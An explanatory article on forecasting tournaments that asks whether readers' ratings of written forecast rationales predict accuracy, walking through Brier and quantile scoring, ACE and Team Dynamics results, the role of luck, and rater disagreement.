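# Do Persuasive Forecast Rationales Predict Accurate Forecasts?

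## What is a forecast rationale, and how is accuracy scored?

A forecast rationale is a forecaster's written explanation for a probability. Someone who puts the chance of a ceasefire by June at 15% might discuss earlier ceasefires, the state of the negotiations and the news that would change their mind. Officials, investors and managers often use rationales to decide which forecasts to trust. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether forecasts with rationales that readers find persuasive are more accurate. The same question applies to language models, which now give reasoning with their forecasts.

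Most written judgment can't be checked against an outcome. A strategy memo, for example, is rarely proved clearly right or wrong, so its reasoning can be measured only by what readers think of it. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, identify this lack of a ground truth as the obstacle to studying explanations in most fields. Forecasting avoids the problem because forecasters write their explanations before the outcome, so they can't fit them to what happened, and the outcome doesn't depend on what readers think. Even so, the written explanation can differ from the thinking behind the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues caution that forecasters leave out what they find hard to put into words, and that some write a justification for a number they reached in another way.

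### Tournaments and their questions

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events, and the organisers score them once they know the outcomes. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, explain why the probabilities have to be numbers. A commentator who says that something "might happen" could mean a 10% or a 90% chance, and if it doesn't happen, he can still claim that it almost did or that it eventually will. One outcome can't refute a forecast of 30% either, but a long run of numerical forecasts produces a record that is hard to dispute.

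Much of the evidence on human forecasters comes from one tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence community had picked, about topics such as the price of Brent crude, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, won. Its members report that its best method of combining forecasts beat the other teams by 40% over the first two years. IARPA then cut off the other teams' funding, according to *The Superforecasters*, an article in the magazine Luckbox. IARPA (2017) later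 released the project's data, which include millions of forecasts made over four years.

The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that there were 2,246 of them at the start of the first year. The project paid $150 that year to everyone who answered enough questions, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board. Some forecasters worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members explained their forecasts to one another. From the second year, the top 2% formed elite teams of "superforecasters".

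A tournament question needs an answer that nobody can dispute afterwards. One of the project's questions was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a confidence vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The question writer adds resolution criteria, which specify how and when the question will be settled. Forecasts can be scored once the question is settled, or resolved. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for question writers, describes a test it credits to Tetlock, in which the writer imagines giving the question to a genuine clairvoyant. The wording is clear enough if the clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because even someone who had seen the future would need to know what counts as decline. If a question still turns out to be ambiguous, forecasting platforms either void it or let an arbiter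 decide, as *Types of specification problems in forecasting* explains.

ACE questions stayed open for 102 days on average, though some closed within days and others ran for more than a year. Forecasters could join a question at any time and change their probability as often as they liked until it closed. The project encouraged but did not require them to submit a rationale with each forecast, and many of the rationales explain nothing. Of the 424,764 rationales in the full data set, about 175,000 consist of one of the ten most common short phrases, many of which forecasters selected from a menu. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appears more than 37,000 times.

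Karvetski and colleagues therefore kept only the first rationale each person gave on a question, and only if the question was yes-or-no and the rationale had at least ten words. That left 55,463 forecast-rationale pairs. Half of these rationales have 35 words or fewer, so the typical one is a short paragraph, much shorter than an analyst's report.

The rest of this section uses one of them as an example. In 2013 the project asked whether the six-party talks, the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme, would resume before 1 January 2014. To count as a resumption, representatives of all six governments (North and South Korea, the United States, Japan, China and Russia) had to meet together at an event officially described as one. The question applied only if the United States had not first announced a delay in handing South Korea wartime command of its own forces. On 20 December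 2013, with less than two weeks left, one forecaster gave a probability of 2%. In a two-sentence rationale, the forecaster wrote that there was hardly any time left to hold the talks, and that the United States was still insisting on discussing nuclear weapons, which Kim Jong Un had shown no sign of accepting.

### The Brier score

The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

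Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. The talks did not resume. Nearly a year after the deadline, *North Korea* (2014), from the Congressional Research Service, still described them as dormant since 2008. Taking the answer as no, the 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, which is close to perfect. If the talks had resumed, it would have scored (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604.

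Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 10%, or hedges and reports 50%, her expected score worsens to 0.25. She gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper", and *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), another study from the tournament, applies the term to the Brier score. A rationale is supposed to explain what the forecaster thinks, but under a rule without this property, she might report a different probability to improve her score.

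Many papers on the tournament use a two-term version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is double the score above. In an example from Mellers and colleagues, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event occurs and 1.62 if it does not. In the single-term version, those scores would be 0.01 and 0.81.

### Two measures of accuracy

A raw Brier score is a poor guide to how good a forecast was, because some questions are much easier than others. Almost anyone could have scored well on the six-party talks with days to go and no sign of a meeting. Timing makes a large difference even on a single question. In the tournament's first year, untrained forecasters who worked alone averaged 0.44 on the two-term scale in a question's first week and 0.31 in its last. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a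 study of a later IARPA tournament, compares this to the baseball season, where the number of teams that can still win the World Series shrinks with each playoff round. Since forecasters choose which questions to answer and when, someone who answered only questions with one very likely outcome, and only in their final week, would look very skilled on raw scores.

Karvetski and colleagues handle this with two measures. For single forecasts they use the Brier score differential, which compares a forecast with the crowd at the moment the forecaster made it. They take the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question, each from a different person, find the median, and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. A positive number means that the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd median on the six-party talks had been 5% (an invented figure), the sums would be these:

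| | Talks do not resume | Talks resume |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the crowd median (5%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Brier score of the forecaster (2%) | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| Differential | +0.0021 | −0.0579 |

So the forecaster beat this imaginary crowd by a tiny margin. If the talks had resumed, the forecaster would have lost to the crowd by about 28 times as much. This imbalance is appropriate when a forecaster gives an unlikely event a lower probability than others do, because the 2% forecast beats 5% on average only if the true chance is below 3.5%, halfway between the two.

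The differential controls for the difficulty of the question and for what people could know on that day, since the crowd faced the same question at nearly the same time. The crowd includes people who wrote no rationale. Karvetski and colleagues intended the crowd forecast as a rolling benchmark for difficulty, not as the best possible forecast. In their sample, 43% of forecasts beat it, 48% did worse, and the rest tied. The measure covers only the forecast that came with the first rationale, so a forecaster who later corrects a bad start gets no credit. Each score also depends a good deal on luck because it is based on a single outcome.

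The researchers measure each forecaster's accuracy with a normalised score averaged over a season, the tournament's unit of several months. For every day a question was open, they compute the Brier score of each person's latest forecast. Anyone who had not yet entered a forecast receives that day's median score, so entering late neither helps nor hurts them for the days missed. The researchers average the daily scores to get one score per person per question. They then subtract this from the average score of everyone on the question and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If the average was 0.20, the standard deviation 0.10 and a forecaster's score 0.15, the result is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.10 = +0.5, or half a standard deviation better than average. Finally, they average these results over all the questions the person answered that season.

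Dividing by the spread puts questions on a similar scale, which the differential alone does not do. Without the division, gaps between people are tiny on a question where everyone is near 2% and large on a contested one. The score also gives credit for updating, because it covers a forecaster's predictions throughout the life of the question. Most importantly, the luck in single outcomes partly cancels out over many questions. For their correlations, Karvetski and colleagues include only people who wrote rationales of at least ten words on at least ten questions in a season. This leaves 1,770 cases, each of which is one forecaster in one season.

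Himmelstein and colleagues use "accuracy" for how well a forecast matched the outcome, and "skill" for the lasting trait that makes some people predictably more accurate than others. The differential measures the accuracy of one forecast, while the season average is a rough estimate of the forecaster's skill. A rationale could in principle be a good sign of one and a poor sign of the other.

### Three meanings of "persuasive"

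People call a text persuasive for different reasons. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) separated these reasons in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, using data from the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters on one platform answered the prompt "Why did you answer the way you did?" and could mark their answer as potentially useful to others. The project then showed the marked answers as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform. These readers did not know who had written a tip or, according to Karvetski and colleagues, what probability the writer had given. They rated the tip's usefulness from 1 to 5 and could then revise their own forecast through a link beside it.

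A tip's rating is the score readers give it. Its influence is the rate at which readers change their own forecasts after reading it. Its benefit is whether those changes made the forecasts more accurate. Schwartz and colleagues recorded only whether each change improved or worsened accuracy, because the size of a change depends on many other things. Benefit can be measured only for tips that led at least one reader to revise a forecast. Of the 8,498 tips with enough words and ratings to study, 4,317 did.

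In the North Korean case, two readers could give the same rationale the same rating even though it improves one reader's forecast and worsens the other's. Suppose the first reader had put the chance of talks at 10%. He finds the rationale useful, rates it 4 and lowers his forecast to 4%. When the talks fail to resume, his Brier score is 0.0016 instead of 0.01. The second reader started at 1%. She also rates the rationale 4, but its mention of continuing American demands makes her think diplomacy is more active than she had supposed, so she raises her forecast to 3%. Her score worsens from 0.0001 to 0.0009.

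How highly readers rate a rationale, whether it changes their minds, and whether it improves their forecasts are all separate from the accuracy of the writer's own forecast. A rationale may contain a fact that helps every reader even though its author drew the wrong forecast from it, and an excellent forecast may come with a one-line rationale that nobody finds worth reading. A high rating could go with an accurate writer, with readers who change their minds, with readers who improve, or with none of these, so each of these relationships has to be measured separately.

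Researchers express the relation between each pair of measures as a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means there is no linear relation, and an r of 1 means the cases lie exactly on a rising straight line. Researchers have found an r of around 0.1 between readers' ratings and the accuracy of single forecasts. At that level, better-rated rationales come with slightly better forecasts on average, but there are so many exceptions that a rationale's rating is little help in judging its forecast.

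## Do readers rate the rationales behind accurate forecasts higher?

Readers rate the rationales behind accurate forecasts higher, but only slightly. Karvetski and colleagues compared ratings with accuracy in two data sets, the final season of the ACE tournament and a later experiment called the Team Dynamics study. For single forecasts, the correlation was 0.07 in ACE and 0.19 in Team Dynamics. When they averaged each person's ratings and compared people instead of forecasts, the correlations were 0.40 in ACE and 0.33 in Team Dynamics.

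Both analyses were exploratory. The main hypotheses, which the researchers registered in advance, concerned a method of scoring rationales with a language model. The researchers added human ratings later as a benchmark for that method. Schwartz and colleagues' earlier study of ACE ratings did not look at how accurate the tips' writers were.

### Ratings in the ACE tournament

The ACE ratings are usefulness scores that readers gave to anonymous tips in the tournament's fourth season. These readers had already forecast the same questions, so they knew the background. They didn't see the writer's probability, although they could usually tell from a rationale which outcome its writer expected.

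The project also tied the readers' rating scale to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from its training course that it had refined over the four seasons. CHAMPS covers general technique: finding comparison classes (similar past cases that show how often such an event happens), looking for the right information, adjusting forecasts as the evidence changes, using mathematical and statistical models, reviewing past errors, and choosing where to spend effort. KNOW covers political analysis: the key players and their incentives, norms and protocols, other perspectives, and wildcards (unlikely events that could upset the forecast). Ratings ran from 1, for a tip that was not at all useful and ignored the checklist, to 5, for one that was extremely useful and applied the checklist very well.

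Readers were therefore judging technique as well as usefulness. The two-sentence rationale about the six-party talks, for example, has no comparison class and no statistics. These readers would probably have given it a low rating, even though its forecast was almost perfect.

The full data set holds 105,780 ratings of 9,831 rationales on 133 questions. Karvetski and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions, and only rationales with at least ten words and at least three ratings. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions, or about 11 ratings per rationale. They then averaged each rationale's ratings.

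These rationales were longer than typical tournament rationales, averaging 133 words against 60 in the main sample, probably because the project used only rationales that their writers had marked as useful. The forecasts behind them were no more accurate than usual, with an average Brier score differential of −0.06, compared with −0.04 in the main sample. Both groups did slightly worse than the crowd.

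Within this group, the correlation between a rationale's average rating and its forecast's Brier score differential was 0.07. With more than 5,000 rationales, even a correlation this small is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But its square is about 0.005, which means that ratings account for roughly half of one percent of the variation in accuracy between these forecasts.

To compare forecasters, the researchers took the 141 people who had written at least ten rationales with three or more ratings each. The correlation between the average rating a person's rationales received and that person's normalised accuracy score for the season was 0.40, which accounts for 16% of the variation in accuracy. The sample is small, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.53.

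The correlation was lower when the researchers included people with fewer rated rationales. With a minimum of five, the sample grew to 242 people and the correlation fell to 0.36. With a minimum of one, it was 0.26 among 409 people. Reading one of a person's rationales is therefore a much weaker guide to their skill than reading ten.

The forecaster-level correlation of 0.40 means that people whose explanations readers like tend to be better forecasters overall. A forecaster's season score covers every question the person answered, including those with no rated rationale, and gives credit for later updates, so the correlation does not show that readers can tell a good forecaster's accurate forecasts from the same person's mistakes. If Anna's rationales average 4 and Ben's average 2, Anna is probably the better forecaster. But if one of Anna's rationales gets a 5 and another gets a 3, those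 ratings may be almost useless for predicting which of the two forecasts will be more accurate.

### Ratings in the Team Dynamics study

The Forecasting Research Institute, where most of the paper's authors work, ran the Team Dynamics study to find out how group size and information sharing affect forecasting accuracy. When Karvetski and colleagues wrote in June 2026, the institute had published only the study's pre-registration, with a full paper still to come. In Stage 2, before any contact with a team, each participant made forecasts alone and wrote rationales for them. In Stage 3, participants rated Stage 2 rationales from 1 to 5 for how helpful they were in updating the rater's own forecasts. The analysis compares these ratings with the accuracy of the Stage 2 forecasts.

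3,143 people wrote 61,796 rationales on 24 questions, which resolved in summer 2025. Some rationales covered two forecasts for different dates, so each person wrote at most 20. The average was 19.7, so nearly everyone answered nearly every question, whereas ACE forecasters chose their own questions. Of the rationales, 42,809 met the same minimum of ten words and three ratings.

The forecasts also took a different form. Forecasters in ACE gave the probability of an event, while those in the Team Dynamics study gave three quantiles of an unknown number, which are the values they thought it had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For example, a forecaster who gives $60, $66 and $74 for the price of a barrel of oil thinks there is a 25% chance that the price will end up below $60 and a 25% chance that it will end up above $74.

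A Brier score can't handle such a forecast, so the researchers used the quantile score, also called pinball loss. For a quantile level α (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75), a stated value q and an actual outcome x, it is:

- α × (x − q) if the outcome is above the stated value
- (1 − α) × (q − x) if the outcome is below it

The forecast's score is the average over the three quantiles. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Misses above and below a stated value are weighted differently because the value should not be equally likely to be too high and too low. At the 25% quantile, each dollar by which the outcome exceeds the stated value adds 0.25 to the score, and each dollar by which it falls short adds 0.75. If the forecaster has placed the value correctly, the outcome will be above it three times as often as below it. The lighter weight on the more frequent misses then balances the heavier weight on the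 rarer ones, so moving the value up or down would worsen the expected score. Like the Brier score, this score rewards people for reporting what they believe.

It also makes forecasters pay for false precision. Suppose a second person gives the same middle value for oil but a much narrower range, with quantiles of $64, $66 and $68. These are the two invented forecasters' scores for two possible prices:

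| | Price turns out to be $70 | Price turns out to be $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range ($60, $66, $74) | 1.83 | 5.50 |
| Narrow range ($64, $66, $68) | 1.67 | 6.67 |

The narrow forecast does a little better when the price lands near it and clearly worse when the price lands far away.

These scores are in each question's units, so an error in dollars can't be averaged with an error in percentage points. The researchers therefore ranked all the forecasts on each question from 0 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate). If a rationale covered two dates, they averaged the two results. A forecaster's accuracy is their average rank over the questions for which they had a qualifying rationale. The analysis includes only the 2,221 people who had at least ten such rationales.

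The average helpfulness rating had a correlation of 0.19 with the rank of single forecasts, accounting for about 3.6% of the variation. That is still weak, but more than two and a half times the ACE correlation. Between forecasters, the correlation was 0.33, accounting for about 11% of the variation.

The forecaster-level result also suggests that more frequent updating doesn't fully explain the ACE figure. People who take trouble over their explanations may also update their forecasts more diligently, which the ACE season score rewards. But the Team Dynamics ranks cover only forecasts from a single stage, with no credit for later changes, and people with better-rated rationales still did better.

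### Where on the scale ratings carry information

A single correlation doesn't show whether ratings distinguish good forecasts from bad ones all along the scale or only identify the very worst. To find out, Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales by average rating into nine groups of equal size and calculated the average accuracy of each group. They did the same with forecasters. Then they compared the lowest and highest groups within each third of the scale.

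The table gives the gain in accuracy from the lowest to the highest group in each third. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally treat a value below .05 as statistically significant.

| | Lowest-rated third | Middle third | Highest-rated third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE forecasts (Brier score differential) | +0.05 (.001) | no significant change (.89) | no significant change (.92) |
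| Team Dynamics forecasts (rank) | +0.07 (below .001) | +0.03 (below .001) | +0.03 (below .001) |
| ACE forecasters (normalised score) | +0.30 (.116) | +0.15 (.128) | −0.11 (.094) |
| Team Dynamics forecasters (rank) | +0.03 (below .001) | +0.01 (.189) | +0.02 (.002) |

In ACE, ratings distinguished forecasts by accuracy only in the lowest-rated third. The worst-rated group had an average differential of −0.10, and the group two steps up had −0.05, close to the average for the whole sample. For example, if the crowd gave an event a 20% chance and it did not happen, a forecast of about 37% would have a differential of −0.10, and one of 30% would have −0.05. Above the bottom third, accuracy barely improved with higher ratings. The gaps were very small compared with the ordinary scatter (p = .89 and .92), even though each group contained nearly 580 rationales.

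So a very poor rating on an ACE tip was a mild warning, but readers had no reason to prefer a highly rated tip to one rated as decent. In the Team Dynamics study, accuracy kept improving further up the scale. The gain in the lowest third equaled moving up seven places among 100 forecasters on the same question, and the gains in the middle and highest thirds equaled three places each.

The results for forecasters are harder to interpret. The 141 people in the ACE sample make groups of only 15 or 16, and none of the three changes is statistically significant. The apparent drop among the best-rated forecasters may be due to chance. The Team Dynamics groups have nearly 250 people each. Their gains are smaller than those for single forecasts, but averaging over ten or more questions pulls people's ranks towards the middle, so a gain of 0.03 means more for a forecaster than for a single forecast.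 Among these forecasters, accuracy rose with ratings at the bottom and top of the scale but did not clearly change in the middle.

### Choosing between two rationales

Correlations don't tell a reader directly how often a rating will lead to the right choice. Suppose someone has two rationales and trusts the forecast whose rationale has the higher rating. How often will that forecast be the more accurate of the two? If ratings and accuracy both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and are jointly normal, the answer depends only on the correlation:

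chance of choosing correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula can be derived by plotting every possible pair of rationales on a chart, with the difference in rating on one axis and the difference in accuracy on the other. The higher-rated rationale belongs to the more accurate forecast whenever both differences have the same sign. With no correlation, the points form a round cloud, and half of them fall in the two quarters where the signs agree. A positive correlation stretches the cloud into those quarters, and the arcsine term gives the extra share of points that land there. For r = 0.07, the arcsine is about 0.070 radians. Dividing it by π gives 0.022, so the chance of choosing correctly is 52.2%.

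Readers might reasonably give more weight to a large difference between ratings. Under the same assumption, if two ratings differ by d standard deviations, the chance becomes Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of this table uses d = 2, roughly the gap between a rationale rated higher than 16% of the others and one rated higher than 84%.

| | r | Any two | Ratings two standard deviations apart |
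|---|---|---|---|
| ACE forecasts | 0.07 | 52% | 54% |
| Team Dynamics forecasts | 0.19 | 56% | 61% |
| Team Dynamics forecasters | 0.33 | 61% | 69% |
| ACE forecasters | 0.40 | 63% | 73% |

Choosing the forecast with the higher-rated rationale would be correct about 52 times out of 100 in the ACE data and about 56 times out of 100 in the Team Dynamics data, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Even when two ratings are far apart, there is a good chance that the lower-rated rationale belongs to the better forecast. Ratings would need to correlate with accuracy at about 0.71 for a reader to choose correctly between any two rationales three times out of four.

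The percentages for forecasters concern which of two people is generally more accurate, and they require at least ten rated rationales from each person. The much lower percentages for single forecasts are the right ones for someone who has read one rationale from each of two strangers and wants to judge those two forecasts.

The percentages are approximations, because none of these measures is normally distributed. Ratings can't go below 1 or above 5, and the Team Dynamics ranks spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Brier score differentials have a long tail of bad results, because a confident mistake loses far more than a good forecast usually gains. In ACE, the percentages also average over two quite different situations. If both rationales come from the middle or from the top of the rating scale, the choice is close to chance, but if the pair includes one of the worst-rated rationales,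 the odds are somewhat better than 52%.

People also usually compare rationales on the same question, whereas these correlations pool all the questions. Pooling probably makes the Team Dynamics figure of 0.19 slightly too low as an estimate of the average correlation within a single question. If readers rate every rationale on certain questions higher, that variation can't help predict ranks, because each question has its own ranking from 0 to 1.

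### Why the two data sets may differ

The forecaster-level results agree reasonably well. The 95% interval for the Team Dynamics correlation is about 0.29 to 0.37, which lies inside the much wider ACE interval. For single forecasts, the intervals are far apart, at about 0.04 to 0.10 in ACE and 0.18 to 0.20 in Team Dynamics. These calculations treat every rationale as independent, but the same people wrote many of them and the Team Dynamics study had only 24 questions, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some of the gap could also come from the particular questions in each data set.

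Karvetski and colleagues conclude that how well human ratings of rationales predict the accuracy of individual forecasts seems to depend on the setting. They did not test which part of the setting matters, so the explanations below are conjectures.

The instructions to raters may explain the difference. Rationales scored higher on the ACE scale if they made good use of a checklist, but a writer can apply every technique on it and still forecast poorly. On the Team Dynamics scale, raters judged whether a rationale helped readers update their own forecasts, which may have focused them on whether it contained anything true and relevant, regardless of style.

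The raters may also have had different information. ACE readers did not see the writer's probability. Karvetski and colleagues do not say whether Team Dynamics raters saw the quantiles. If those raters did, they could have marked down rationales attached to implausible numbers, and some of the correlation would reflect their opinion of the forecast rather than their opinion of the explanation.

Selection could also have weakened the ACE correlation. Writers submitted their own tips for rating, so raters probably never saw many thin or careless rationales. Ratings in ACE were informative mainly at the bottom of the scale, so removing weak rationales would have removed the cases in which ratings were most informative. Lack of expertise is an unlikely reason for the weaker result, because the ACE raters were experienced forecasters.

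The form of the questions might also matter. It is hard to judge a probability from a yes-or-no outcome, since a forecast of 30% can be sensible whether or not the event happens. With a numerical question, the score measures how close the forecaster came. Numerical questions also often have an obvious starting point, such as today's oil price, and a reader can see whether the writer looked it up. Ranking may have helped by limiting the effect of extreme errors, since a disastrous forecast can greatly lower an average Brier score differential but can only come last in a ranking.

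When Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score the same rationales, its scores correlated more strongly with single-forecast accuracy in ACE (0.23) than in Team Dynamics (0.16), the reverse of the pattern for human ratings. If selection or yes-or-no outcomes had made accuracy in ACE hard to predict from any reading of the text, the model's scores should have correlated less strongly there too. The raters' instructions and information are therefore more likely explanations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had fitted the scoring formula to earlier ACE seasons, which gave it an advantage on ACE rationales.

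## How much of the weak link is chance?

A good part of the weak link is chance, because a forecast's score depends on an outcome that even the best reasoning can't settle in advance. In the ACE data, a forecaster's accuracy over a whole previous season correlates at only 0.13 with the accuracy of one new forecast, about twice the 0.07 for readers' ratings. Chance doesn't explain all of it, because a language model's scores for the same rationales reached a correlation of 0.23 with the same outcomes.

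### What one outcome reveals

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%. Forecaster A says 80% and forecaster B says 60%. These are their Brier scores:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| B (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

A's forecast is the best possible, but B scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. Anyone who judged the two rationales by that outcome would conclude that B had reasoned better.

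Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, splits the expected score into two parts. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, is the same for everyone, however good their reasoning. Only the second part depends on the forecaster. B's error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, and an error of 10 points would add 0.01. Moderate mistakes in a probability add little on average, so they are hard to detect among much larger swings due to luck.

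Those swings are also larger for more confident forecasts. A's score changes by 0.60 depending on the outcome, and B's by 0.20. MacKay (2025) calls this sensitivity "exposure" in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction to scoring forecasts. Exposure is zero for a forecast of 50% and grows as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. One unlucky result can therefore give a confident forecast a very bad score even if the reasons for it were excellent, while a forecast near 50% never scores very badly.

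A's advantage becomes visible over many questions. A gains 0.12 on B each time an event happens and loses 0.28 each time one doesn't, so A leads if more than 70% of the events happen. With 25 independent questions like this one, A needs at least 18 events to happen. The chance of that is about 89%, so B still has the better record about one time in nine.

B's error is quite large, and smaller differences take more questions to detect. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true chances spread from 5% to 95%. In 78% of the tournaments, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 points beat one whose probabilities were typically off by 15. He also calculates a simpler case, where every event has a true chance of 50%. There, someone who is always off by 10 points has about a 15% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and about a 2% chance over 400.

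Identifying the best forecaster in a large field is harder still. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. The many slightly worse ones erred in different directions, and a few scored higher because they happened to err towards what occurred. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that in a smaller contest, with 10 questions and 200 forecasters, the top three places may owe as much to luck as to skill.

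Aldous's result depends on his assumptions about the contestants. The most accurate contestants did better when he removed near-perfect forecasters from the field. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction. His simulations suggest that skill can take a long time to show in forecasters' scores, but they are not a reliable estimate of how much luck there was in ACE.

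### How luck shrinks a correlation

Noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with everything else, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the luck in forecast scores is unrelated to the ratings, then:

measured correlation = correlation with true quality × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality)

To see how strong the effect is, suppose half the people in a large group forecast like A and half like B. Each person answers their own set of questions, all with a true chance of 80% and a crowd median of 70%. A perfect reader gives every rationale from the A-like forecasters the same high rating and every rationale from the B-like forecasters the same low rating, so the ratings follow true quality exactly.

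The Brier score differential for a single forecast still varies mostly by luck. A beats the crowd by 0.05 if the event happens and loses to it by 0.15 if it doesn't, while B loses by 0.07 if it happens and wins by 0.13 if it doesn't. The variance of these differentials is 0.0068, of which only 0.0004, or about 6%, comes from the real difference between the two kinds of forecaster. The square root of that share is 0.24, so the perfect reader's ratings have a correlation of 0.24 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

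Averaging each person's differentials over several questions reduces the luck and leaves the real difference intact:

| Questions per person | Chance that A's record beats B's on the same questions | Correlation for a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.49 |
| 25 | 89% | 0.78 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.93 |

(The dip at five questions is real. A wins small amounts often and loses a large amount occasionally, so two failed events out of five are enough to put B ahead.)

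If a reader's ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, each figure in the last column would be halved. The ratings would correlate at 0.12 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.39 with average accuracy over 25 questions, even though the reader's judgment is the same in both cases. A gap like the one in ACE, between 0.07 for forecasts and 0.40 for forecasters, can therefore arise largely from how accuracy is measured.

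The exact figures depend on the invented group. If its forecasters differed more in quality, luck would account for a smaller share of the variation and the correlations would be higher. Nobody can calculate the corresponding limit for ACE directly, because the true chances of its events are unknown.

### A track record as a benchmark

A practical alternative is to see how well other information predicts the same forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues did this by linking each ACE season to the next. They took people with at least five scored questions in the earlier season and at least five in the later one with rationales of ten words or more. That gave them 990 cases over three pairs of seasons. They then compared several facts about each forecaster with the accuracy of single forecasts in the later season and with the forecaster's average over that season:

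| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with accuracy over the season |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Average number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Length of rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy over the next season, but it predicts the accuracy of any one forecast only very weakly. The correlation for single forecasts was 0.13, and it was similar in all three pairs (0.14, 0.13 and 0.12). If forecasters didn't differ in skill, the season correlation would be near zero too. The gap between 0.13 and 0.70 is what one would expect if people differ reliably in skill and single outcomes are mostly noise.

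The 0.70 correlation probably overstates how stable skill is. For this comparison, Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's season score by the share of questions they answered, so someone who answered half the questions and beat the average by half a standard deviation on them got 0.25. People who are active one year are often active the next, so some of the correlation may reflect consistent participation.

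Data from the later IARPA tournament provide a check without this adjustment. Himmelstein and colleagues split each season's questions into the half that resolved first and the half that resolved later, then correlated people's accuracy across the halves. Among 326 volunteers in the first season, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they measured accuracy. Among 547 paid participants in the second season, it was 0.54 on the simplest measure and 0.60 on one that allowed for the timing of forecasts. The volunteers answered about 14 questions on average and the paid participants about 55, so luck affected the second group's scores less. The groups differed in other ways too, but skill was clearly stable in both.

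In the first season of the same study, once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. At first, the most useful measure of past performance was the number of forecasts a person had made. Measured accuracy became more useful only after about 40 questions.

The ACE ratings, at 0.07, look less weak against this benchmark. They predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about half as well as a season's track record did. The Team Dynamics ratings, at 0.19, did better than the track record, although on different questions and with a different measure of accuracy.

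But readers could do better than 0.13, because a track record is the same for all of a person's forecasts and can't separate the good ones from the bad ones, whereas a reader might notice that one rationale rests on a mistake. The language model's correlation of 0.23 shows that a higher correlation was possible on the same rationales that ACE readers rated. Luck can't explain why the readers did worse than the model, because the researchers compared both sets of scores with the accuracy of the same 5,190 forecasts, and luck should have shrunk both correlations by about the same factor. The model did have the advantage of seeing each forecaster's probability.

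### Disagreement between raters

Ratings are also noisy. If readers disagree about which rationales are good, their average rating might be too erratic to predict anything. Karvetski and colleagues examined 850 pairs of ACE raters who had each rated at least 100 of the same rationales. The average correlation between two raters was 0.33, and the average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24.

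Simplifying the scale didn't help the raters agree, even though they were experienced forecasters working from a shared checklist. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, 3 or below and above 3, the raters in a pair agreed 68.6% of the time. The kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 64% of the time.

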